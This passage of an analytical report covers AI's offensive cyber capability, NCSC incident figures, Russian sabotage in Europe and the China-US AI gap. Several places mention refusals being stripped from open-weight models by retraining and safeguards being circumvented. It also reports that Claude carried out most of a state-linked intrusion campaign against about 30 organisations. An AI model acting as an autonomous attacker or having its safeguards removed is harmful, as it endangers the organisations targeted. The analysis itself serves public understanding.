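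This is good evidence against the idea that AI has made ordinary security useless. But it covers only attacks the NCSC knows about, and truly new techniques are the most likely to go unnoticed. Zero Energy also suggests that the argument may not hold for much longer, because the models in it devised their own techniques against a network whose reviewers had found no way through.

### How soon attackers could have the best models

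The NCSC's tone changed on 1 December, when Haigh used its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to respond to the Zero Energy results. He wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. He added that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

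The November alert's "no new capability" and Haigh's "a major step change" appeared a week apart but describe different things. The alert was about what attackers were doing with cheap models and free tools, while Haigh was writing about what the best models can do with their safeguards off. How much warning defenders get depends on how long those capabilities take to reach the attackers described in the alert.

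The most likely route is through open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers cannot monitor how the models are used, ban users or take the models back, and users can often remove a model's refusals with further training. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, the best open model of June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks and one from seven months earlier on simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

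AISI put the cost of one attempt at a simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far on The Last Ones, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. There is some sign that states are using open models too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining them instead of building their own.

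Haigh predicted that open models comparable to the Astra models will probably arrive during 2027, based on a gap of four to six months between closed and open models. That assumes the gap stays about the same. AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the sudden jumps of Mythos and GPT-5.5, so the wait could be longer. It could be shorter for attackers who buy access to closed models from illegal resellers or find ways around the safeguards.

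### Why the count of serious incidents fell

The NCSC's incident figures seem to contradict these warnings. In the year to August 2026 it rated 80 incidents nationally significant, down from 204 the year before. The label covers the NCSC's top three severity categories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the 2025 figures. The earlier total is presumably the source of the "more than 200" in Jarvis's April speech.

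| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant | Share of supported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

A smaller caseload explains roughly a third of the fall. If the NCSC had given the label to 48% of its cases again, the total for 2026 would still have dropped to about 160. The rest is because the share of cases given the label halved, which means either that the cases were milder or that staff applied the label more strictly.

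CPO Magazine pointed out that the number of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 in 2024 to 204 in 2025, even though the total caseload was similar. The 2025 figure looks like the exception, since the number fell to 80 the following year. The magazine linked the 2025 rise to a wave of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Two other figures make a stricter label plausible. Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in a lecture at the defence think tank RUSI that the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds that the NCSC believed about three quarters of them had links to states. That period overlaps by nine months with the year in which the NCSC counted only 80 nationally significant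 incidents of any kind, which means that many attacks on infrastructure cannot have received the label.

The other figure, which The Independent quoted from Horne at the time of the lecture, is about four nationally significant attacks a week. At that rate, the NCSC would have recorded more than 150 between September and late May, nearly twice its eventual total for the whole year. Horne may have been repeating the previous year's average.

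None of this proves that the definition changed. ITPro and techUK both reported the new total, but neither mentions a new definition or gives another reason for the fall. Until the NCSC explains it, the fall to 80 is poor evidence that serious attacks have more than halved. For the same reason, the earlier rise to 204 was poor evidence that they had doubled, although Jarvis used it that way in April. The number of reports, which rose by 6%, is unaffected by the label but depends on whether victims choose to report attacks.

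The count ended on 31 August, and the NCSC says AI-driven attacks began to rise in September, so the figures cannot show whether they did.

### The forecasts for 2028

Alongside the annual review, the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment of AI-enabled threats up to 2028. Its prediction of a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, using AI-powered malware, made headlines. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reported that the NCSC called this "highly likely", whereas techUK's summary uses only "likely". In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75%, and "highly likely" means 80 to 90%.

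Even the higher figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a single attack could fulfil the prediction even if AI made no difference to the damage. Criminals already attack infrastructure with ransomware, and LameHug used a language model to generate commands, so an attack would only need to combine the two. Horne's forecast at RUSI would be harder to fulfil. He said that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across the country's infrastructure. In November he also spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. The next annual figures should show whether that rise happened, provided the NCSC counts incidents in the same way.

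The NCSC's earlier forecasts have a mixed record. The first said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. The second, which ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported, predicted the same up to 2027 and said the increase would come from better versions of existing methods, not new ones. So far, the NCSC's own evidence largely supports the prediction about methods, but its figures less clearly show a rise in volume. The number of cases it handled was flat in 2025 and fell by a fifth in 2026, and the "marked rise" it reported in November began after that count had closed.

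## Russian sabotage, spying and cyber attacks in Europe

Keast-Butler gave Russia as her example of a threat "in the here and now" and placed its activity in "the grey zone between peace and war". British officials had described Russia in similar terms for months. In early December 2025 the Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper, spoke of a "full spectrum campaign" of sabotage, airspace violations and cyber attacks (UK government, *The Foreign Secretary's Locarno centenary speech*). A week later Metreweli, the head of MI6, listed cyber attacks on infrastructure, drones over airports and bases, aggressive activity at sea, arson and sabotage, and propaganda. Keast-Butler also mentioned assassination attempts and the smuggling of Western technology, but not drones.

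### How it works

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, the allies treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) pointed out that NATO has never defined when hostile acts short of open war amount to an armed attack. A state that wants to hurt NATO members without fighting them can therefore choose acts that few governments would call an armed attack, such as setting fire to a warehouse or breaking a cable. These acts do limited damage and could be mistaken for ordinary crimes or accidents.

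Russia also rarely sends its own officers to carry out attacks. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Cole reported figures from the intelligence firm Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64% of hybrid incidents before 2022 but have carried out fewer than one in ten since 2024.

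A November 2026 study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, described the people who replaced them. According to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026), most are unskilled recruits, often criminals or vulnerable people hired online, and some do not know what is in the packages they carry. A smaller but growing group can build bombs. Russian officers still handle the most important targets themselves. The IISS thinks the Kremlin probably sets the priorities and leaves the intelligence services to run the operations.

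Police can arrest the recruits, but the organisers are usually in Russia. Police make more arrests per incident in the Baltic states, where Dragonfly counted 89 arrests across 100 incidents between January 2022 and August 2026, compared with 69 across 210 in Germany, France and Britain. Part of the gap arises because drone, ship and cyber incidents have not led to arrests.

Before a government accuses another state, it needs evidence that it can show to allies without revealing its sources, and gathering that evidence can take months. It then has few options between a protest and the use of force. Most governments have imposed sanctions, expelled diplomats or published the names of the officers responsible. A few have gone further. Germany moved to close a Russian consulate and a cultural centre in September 2026, and in November Estonia announced that it would close all its border crossings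 with Russia over a suspected plot against a drone manufacturer. The IISS judges that such measures hinder Russian operations but have not deterred them.

### Cables and pipelines

Keast-Butler said GCHQ was exposing Russia's "intent, motives and underwater capabilities", but she did not claim that Russia had cut a British cable. The public evidence from British waters also concerns preparation. According to the UK government's *Defence Secretary speech on threats to the UK*, the Russian ship Yantar, which gathers intelligence and maps undersea cables, threatened British waters between 5 and 11 November 2025. When the Royal Navy and RAF followed it north of Scotland, it directed lasers at the pilots. The Russian embassy replied that Russia had no interest in Britain's underwater communications. According to The Record, the submarine operation that Britain disclosed in April 2026 was near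 important seabed infrastructure, and Britain forced it to retreat.

Undersea cables in the Baltic Sea have been damaged, but it is hard to prove who intended it. On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and broke a power cable and several telecoms cables. Finnish officials said the ship belonged to the "shadow fleet", the ageing ships that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the charges against the captain and two officers because it lacked jurisdiction. It did not rule that the damage was deliberate or that Russia had ordered it.

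### The attack on Poland's energy grid

The best documented case is a cyber attack on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a combined heat and power plant on 29 December 2025, during freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to such attacks, explains how the intruders worked.

Each farm had a firewall device that also let engineers log in from the internet with only a password. Operators commonly used the same passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could give access to many of them. The attackers found industrial controllers that still had their factory-set passwords. On some they installed corrupted software that made the controller restart endlessly, and on others they deleted the files. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska calculated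 that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

The heat and power plant supplies heat to nearly half a million people. Intruders had been active in its network as early as March. In December they tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, on its computers, but the plant's security software blocked it.

In August 2026 CERT Polska disclosed an attack on a second plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers reached the plant from a wind farm through a private mobile network that the industry trusted. They shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Engineers were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant first blamed a contractor's mistake. Staff restored the system before any customer lost heat, and CERT Polska then took more than three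 months to work out what had happened.

British ministers made the attack sound somewhat worse than this. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* said the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to heating, and the agency found no danger to the stability of the grid. A Polish minister also said the country had come "very close" to a blackout. The technical findings show a serious threat to heating in midwinter, but not a threat of a national power cut.

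Investigators also disagreed about the culprit. The security companies ESET and Dragos first blamed Sandworm, a group linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. CERT Polska traced the servers and routers behind the attack to a different group, linked to the Federal Security Service (FSB), but could not rule out that Sandworm was involved. On 13 July 2026, more than six months after the attack, Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 and announced their first joint cyber sanctions. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* describes Centre 16 as the FSB's signals intelligence arm, which makes it a rough counterpart of GCHQ. Vladimir Putin had said in June that European claims of Russian sabotage and cyber attacks were baseless and served to justify Europe's own "aggressive plans".

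### Arson, parcels and a drone

In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The fire caused about £1 million of damage and hurt nobody. Dylan Earl, who organised the attack, had taken instructions over Telegram from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that Britain has banned as terrorist. A British court sentenced him to 17 years in October 2025.

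In July 2024 a courier sent four parcels from Vilnius with incendiary devices hidden in massage cushions, according to Lithuanian prosecutors, who named 15 suspects and linked the plot to the GRU. One parcel caught fire at Leipzig airport, one in a lorry in Poland and one at a warehouse in Birmingham. The fourth failed. The Leipzig parcel was waiting for a cargo flight, and the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service later said that only luck had prevented a crash.

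There was also an attack in Leipzig in August 2026. Fakti.bg's *Russian sabotage in Europe up 16% in a year* (2026) reports that a drone carrying explosives was found near a Ukrainian Antonov cargo aircraft on 4 August, and that investigators suspect a second drone hit a DHL plane. Germany blamed Russia within a month. Between 23 September and 18 October, arsonists attacked ground stations of the satellite internet service Starlink in Poland, Bulgaria and Lithuania. Lithuanian police linked all three fires to the same group.

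Russia denies involvement in such attacks. In November 2026, MI5 and the Ministry of Defence warned British companies that supply Ukraine's armed forces that they could be targets. The Russian embassy in London said Russia had "no plans, reasons or intentions to attack", according to UNN's *Russian sabotage incidents in Europe increased by 16% over the year* (2026).

### Assassination attempts

The firmest findings of Russian state responsibility concern older cases. In December 2021 a Berlin court sentenced a Russian, Vadim Krasikov, to life in prison for shooting dead a Chechen exile in a city park in 2019, and ruled that the Russian state had ordered the murder. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that Putin must have authorised the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which was meant to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. Skripal survived,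 but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after handling the bottle the attackers had used to carry the poison. Russia denied responsibility for both attacks.

In a more recent British case, a London court in May 2025 sentenced six Bulgarians, hired amateurs who had spied for Russia across Europe. Their leaders had discussed kidnapping or killing two journalists, including Roman Dobrokhotov, the editor of The Insider. These cases establish that Russia is willing to kill people in Europe, but not that such attacks have increased, because the best-proven ones took place before the invasion of Ukraine.

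### Spying and smuggled technology

Much Russian activity is ordinary espionage. In a July 2026 report, the French government said Centre 16 had stolen a large volume of data from a research institute that works with the defence industry. It said Centre 16 had also broken into ministry systems in 2014 and the network of the French embassy in Moscow in 2018. British officials said Russia had also used passwords stolen by Lumma Stealer, a criminal program that had infected at least 2,100 victims in Britain in six months. They did not say how many of those victims interested Russian intelligence.

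Smuggling gets less attention but may matter more to the war, since Russian weapons depend on Western electronics. In July 2024 a court in Stuttgart sentenced a German-Russian businessman to six years and nine months in prison for exporting about 120,000 electronic parts to Russia, including types used in its Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones. Smuggling fits oddly with the rest of the list, because smugglers want to go unnoticed and aren't trying to frighten anyone.

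### Is Russia "scaling up"?

Estimates of Russian sabotage in Europe depend on the starting point and on what the researchers counted. The analyst Seth Jones has published a much narrower count than the IISS and Dragonfly, and Small Wars Journal (2025) cited his count. bne IntelliNews reported the earlier IISS result in *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026).

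| Counted by | What the count covers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IISS | Sabotage | 2023 to 2024 | Almost quadrupled |
| Jones | Sabotage and attempted sabotage | January to June 2025 | Only four incidents, a steep fall |
| IISS | Sabotage | Year to September 2026 | Up 16% |
| Dragonfly | All incidents potentially linked to Russia | January to August 2026 | 194, up 62% |

Sabotage clearly rose up to 2024, but the trend since then is less clear. A 16% increase in sabotage incidents made headlines in November, but UA.News' *Number of Russia-attributed sabotage incidents in Europe rises 16%* (2026) adds that the IISS recorded less Russian activity overall. The article's percentages imply that the total fell from about 100 incidents to about 90.

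The incidents also came in waves. The IISS recorded 61 between September and December 2025 and 25 in August and September 2026. If the autumn incidents were spread evenly, that leaves only about 20 for the seven months from January to July 2026, or fewer than three a month. By this measure, Keast-Butler said Russia was scaling up during a lull, although a new wave began about ten weeks later.

Dragonfly, by contrast, recorded an increase for the same months, from about 120 incidents in 2025 to 194. But more than a third of the 194 were stray military drones from the war in Ukraine. Russia is responsible for the danger when one of its drones strays into Romania and comes down there, but that isn't evidence of a plan to sabotage Romania. Without the drones, fewer than 130 incidents remain. The 2025 total presumably included some drones too, so other incidents probably did increase, but by much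 less than the overall total.

The stronger evidence for "scaling up" is that attacks have become more severe. In the IISS data, arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 in a year, and incidents with explosives from 4 to 11. Some of the newer bombs have timers or remote detonators. Dragonfly found that half of suspected sabotage incidents since June 2026 targeted military or defence-industry sites, up from fewer than one in ten before.

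Keast-Butler also called the activity "daily". Dragonfly's total is less than one incident a day across Europe, so her description can only be accurate if it counts hacking attempts, surveillance and propaganda, which these researchers mostly leave out. Much of that activity is visible to GCHQ but not to the public.

### Almost half a million dead

Outsiders estimate Russian deaths in several ways. The Russian news site Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service, for example, search obituaries, social media and cemeteries to collect the names of soldiers they can confirm as dead. This gives a reliable minimum, but it misses anyone whose family or town published nothing.

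A second method uses Russia's register of inheritance cases. Researchers compare the number of men whose estates appear there with the number they would expect in peacetime, then adjust for those who left nothing to inherit. Mediazona and Meduza, another exiled news site, used this method to estimate that about 165,000 soldiers had died by the end of 2024. The register runs months behind, and soldiers whose bodies have not been recovered may take much longer to appear.

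Governments and think tanks often start from total casualties and estimate what share died. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington put Russian casualties at about 1.2 million by December 2025, including up to 325,000 killed. That is between two and three wounded men for each death.

Keast-Butler's figure is much higher. For both to be right, more than 150,000 soldiers would have had to die in the five months before her lecture, or about 1,000 a day. *Defence Secretary John Healey MP Mansion House Defence and Security Lecture 2025* (Healey, 2025), given in October 2025, put Russia's losses at over a million troops in 1,335 days of war. That is about 750 a day, and it almost certainly includes the wounded. A sudden jump to 1,000 deaths a day is unlikely, so GCHQ and CSIS probably disagree about the whole war, not just its latest months.

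The estimates may differ mainly in how many of the wounded survive. If Russia had about 1.3 million casualties by late May, half a million deaths would mean fewer than two wounded men for each man killed. That ratio is low for a modern army, but possible in a war in which drones attack the wounded and the people trying to evacuate them. GCHQ might have intercepted Russia's own casualty reports, which would be better evidence than any of the public methods provide. Her figure is best treated as a high but possible estimate.

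### The risk of miscalculation

She says the risk of miscalculation is as high as she has ever seen it. Miscalculation could mean several different mistakes, some of which have nearly happened.

The simplest risk is that Russia causes more damage than it intended. Its officers may want a fire in a warehouse, but they rely on recruits who do not know what they are carrying and on parcels that may be on a plane when they ignite. The number of attacks also makes a disaster more likely, even if most of them are minor. If each of the 25 arson and explosives incidents in the latest IISS count had had a 2% chance of killing many people (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such disaster in the year would have been about 40%.

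The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals, threats remain* (2026) quotes the IISS warning that "a mass-casualty incident is possible". If sabotage killed a hundred people, a government that had answered a warehouse fire with sanctions would face demands for a much stronger response. It might seize Russian ships or attack the networks of the intelligence service responsible. Russia could take that as the start of a wider attack and respond with force, even if neither side wanted a war.

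Russia could also misjudge what NATO will tolerate. Each attack that brings only sanctions may persuade Russian officers that a bigger one would be safe, and since NATO has not said where the threshold lies, they might find out only by crossing it. The vagueness has some benefit for NATO, because if it published a threshold, Russia would know exactly how much it could do without risking war.

Another danger is blaming the wrong party. In Poland, plant staff mistook a real attack for a contractor's error. Mistaking an accident for an attack would be more dangerous during a crisis. Someone could also deliberately cause the wrong party to be blamed. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in November that Russia had planned a deadly attack near the Kaliningrad border and intended to blame Ukraine, though its report is the only public evidence of the plan.

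Even so, more than four years of sabotage have not led to fighting between Russia and NATO. European governments responded cautiously even to an explosive drone beside a cargo plane, and Russia has so far avoided acts that would plainly count as an armed attack. This record is somewhat reassuring about how both sides make decisions, but less so about accidents, because only luck kept the Leipzig parcel off a plane.

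### Does "hybrid war" exaggerate?

Critics of the term "hybrid war" argue that it groups together acts that have little in common. Almost every state spies, including Britain, and propaganda, unlike murder, is often legal. When analysts put all these acts under one heading, a stray drone counts the same as an assassination, and the word "war" makes them sound like a military campaign. The term can also suggest more central planning than exists. The historian Mark Galeotti, who coined the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" for a supposed Russian blueprint for such warfare, later apologised for it because no such doctrine existed. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, again rejected the accusation of hybrid war in September 2026.

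Many of these acts appear to serve one purpose. More than half of the incidents in the latest IISS count hit military industry, transport or energy, and the worst affected countries, Poland and Germany, are the main supply routes to Ukraine. Vandals and ordinary criminals would be unlikely to choose those targets so consistently. Police who treat each fire as a separate crime could miss an organiser behind several of them.

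Both arguments can be right, because a common purpose justifies investigating the acts together but not adding them into one total. Keast-Butler's list ranged from cable mapping to assassination without distinguishing what Russia had done from what it might be preparing to do. It also left out how little Russia has achieved. The IISS concluded that the campaign has failed in its main aim, because European governments still arm Ukraine and their defence spending rose by 12.6% in 2025.

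### How much of this involves AI

Very little of this Russian activity depends on AI. The organisers in the Leyton case used Telegram and money. None of that case, the parcel plot, the Starlink fires or the killings is known to have depended on AI. The Polish attackers relied mainly on weak passwords and simple scripts that worked through a list of devices in order.

CERT Polska did find one trace of AI. A language model had probably written the file-overwriting function in the wiper used against the manufacturer, because the function contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to add. It overwrote only about two thirds of each file, which looked like a shortcut but was much slower than overwriting the whole file. The function did help conceal the attackers' identity, because it had no distinctive features that CERT Polska could use to identify them.

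## China and the claim of a narrowing window

Keast-Butler spoke much less about China than about Russia. She called China "a tech superpower with sophisticated cyber, intelligence and military capabilities", and said it "certainly" recognised that data is a strategic asset. She warned of "a narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead in "technology and data", but did not say how large their lead was or when the window would close. The size of any lead looks quite different depending on whether it is measured with public data on AI models, chips, research or hacking.

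### How her description of China changed

Two years earlier, Keast-Butler (2024) said in *CYBERUK 2024* that Russia and Iran posed immediate threats but that China was "the epoch-defining challenge". GCHQ devoted more resources to China than to any other mission. She said China had built advanced cyber capabilities, could draw on a growing market of commercial hackers and data brokers, and wanted to dominate global technology standards within 10 to 15 years. She also said Britain wanted to work with China on climate change, trade and AI safety.

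The 2026 lecture contains neither the ranking of threats nor the offer to cooperate. Calling China a "superpower" is a stronger statement about its capabilities, since it implies that China already has that power, but it is not an accusation. The change may be partly political. The phrase "epoch-defining challenge" came from the Conservative government's 2023 foreign policy review, and that government lost power less than two months after the 2024 speech. The new wording is therefore weak evidence that GCHQ's own assessment has changed.

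### The newest figures

"Tech" covers more than AI, but AI has some of the best public measurements. The table compares China with the United States because the lead that Keast-Butler wants to keep is mostly American. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the model scores, which come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The chip figures are estimates by the American research group Epoch AI, which expresses computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) reports the data-centre capacity. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports the research figures, which come from Stanford University's AI Index.

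| Measure | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the best public model, late 2026 | 47 | 65 | Recently wider |
| AI computing power of chips made in 2026 | 880,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | Very large |
| Data-centre capacity in operation | 24 GW | 56 GW | Probably closing |
| Papers among the 100 most cited in AI, 2024 | 41 | 46 | Closing |
| Share of all AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.6% | China ahead |
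| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | China ahead |

### Frontier models

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other trackers disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. Stanford's report said it had "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, said the gap was widening and put a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and that Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly constant gap.

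Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of test. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reached first place on a coding leaderboard run by Arena. Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare the models' answers. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it "significantly below" the newest frontier models.

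One test used 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives average scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it has some ability but is not reliable. Programmers can evidently like a model for everyday work even if it fails at the hardest tasks, which matter more to a signals intelligence agency.

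A gap that stays the same in months can also grow in ability, so analysts can accurately describe it as either steady or widening. At the pace of progress AISI estimated in February, a model seven months behind the leader can manage hacking tasks only about a third as long. At AISI's older, slower estimate, it could manage tasks just over half as long.

Public release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

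### Open-weight models and copying

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is roughly the gap between China and the United States. AISI found that this gap in hacking ability had shrunk to between four and seven months by June 2026. For general abilities, Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January. By this measure, the window was narrowing when Keast-Butler spoke.

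The gap may have widened since. Mozilla estimated in September that open models were three to six months behind, but Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. One reason is that the US government has tightened its rules on renting American chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result.

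The other reason is a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Chinese companies can also distil American models, and Anthropic said that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

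The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about half of that lead. ChinaTalk acknowledges that there is little evidence for the second figure. If it is roughly right, how long the window lasts depends heavily on how well American companies guard their models.

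Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers already offer access through foreign accounts. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects code less well than mathematics, since a Chinese developer can collect the finished code and run it to see whether it works. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a researcher writing about the Chinese laboratories is somewhat baffled that American companies have so many more resources and still "can't seem to pull away".

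### Chips and data centres

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Huawei does not publish the number of chips there, so the researchers measured the cooling equipment in satellite images. That equipment limits how much heat the buildings can shed, which indicates how much power the chips use. The researchers then checked the result against the size of the site's substation and backup generators (Xataka, *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*).

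Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's computing capacity at about 81,000 H100 equivalents and projects 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 2 is also due to grow, so Horinger's share may not rise.

Two sites are a poor basis for comparing the two countries, because Chinese developers also use other sites and rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that China can use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including rented and smuggled chips, and that this will rise to 8.8 million in 2027. American-designed chips would still make up about 65% of the 2027 capacity. The institute estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese rivals.

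China has plenty of electricity and builds data centres quickly, but it is held back by its supply of chips. Világgazdaság reports that data centres around Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, typically take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. It also reports that China has about 50 gigawatts more under construction or announced. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, one Ulanqab developer built its first 120 megawatts in less than a year at a fifth of the American cost. But Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same electricity as the chips used in China, so a Chinese site with the same power supply as an American one would have only 40% of its computing capacity.

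Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. American export controls also keep the company that makes its chips from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is now about seven times as powerful as Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027, so the window is not narrowing in chips.

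### Research

China already publishes the most AI research. In 2021 the United States led among the most-cited papers, with 64 of the top 100 to China's 33, but by 2024 the two were nearly level.

Patent counts are less informative, because companies and universities can file many patents of little value. Business Today notes that the United States still leads in high-impact patents. Published papers help everyone who reads them, including American companies, which employ many of China's best researchers. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

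### Where Britain stands

Little of the lead is British, which Keast-Butler's phrase "the UK and our allies" obscures. Epoch AI's data includes no British company among the developers of frontier models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

The gap in computing is even larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China 15%, while Britain played only a marginal role. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the most powerful supercomputer in Britain when it opened in July 2025, has 5,448 chips of the H100 generation. That is about 7% of Horinger's total, which is in turn 7% of Colossus 2's. Private companies have been planning larger British sites, so this comparison will become outdated.

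Britain is strong in testing AI. AISI's results are taken seriously abroad, and American companies let it examine their models. But Britain is behind China in building AI on most of the measures in the table, and its "window" depends on continued access to American technology.

### What Chinese hackers have done

Outsiders can't say who is ahead in state hacking, because nobody publishes a score for it and Britain and the United States keep most of their own operations secret. Outsiders can only examine the campaigns that governments have blamed on China.

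In 2021 hackers entered the systems of the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, and stayed for more than a year. They got in through known flaws in its email server for which patches already existed. They had access to the Commission's emails and to copies of the electoral registers, which held the names and addresses of about 40 million people. In 2024 the NCSC judged it highly likely that actors affiliated with the Chinese state were responsible, and said that Chinese intelligence would probably use such data for large-scale espionage and to pursue critics abroad. The NCSC also concluded that APT31, a group linked to the Chinese state, had almost certainly scouted the email accounts of British parliamentarians in 2021, but found no sign that it had got into them.

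China also targets critics abroad by means other than hacking. In May 2026 a British court convicted a border officer and a former Hong Kong trade official of spying on dissidents for China. Quiroz-Gutierrez called the case the first of its kind.

Other campaigns reached far beyond Britain. In 2021 Britain and its allies blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers that affected more than a quarter of a million machines worldwide. A group called Salt Typhoon later broke into American telephone companies. American officials said in November 2024 that it had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. In August 2025 Britain and 12 other countries linked three Chinese technology companies to a wider campaign that overlapped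 with Salt Typhoon's. The NCSC said it had seen some of this activity in Britain.

Volt Typhoon, another group, seems to have been more interested in future sabotage than in stealing secrets. The Five Eyes countries warned in February 2024 that it had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that it was pre-positioning, or securing access in advance so that it could disrupt those services in a crisis or war. The hackers mainly used administrative tools already on the machines, so their activity looked like ordinary maintenance. The allies have not publicly described comparable access to Britain's power or water networks.

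In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. It said Claude carried out most of the operation and a few of the attacks succeeded. If Anthropic identified the group correctly, Chinese spies were using an American frontier model within months of its release, so a lead in building models doesn't guarantee a lead in using them for espionage.

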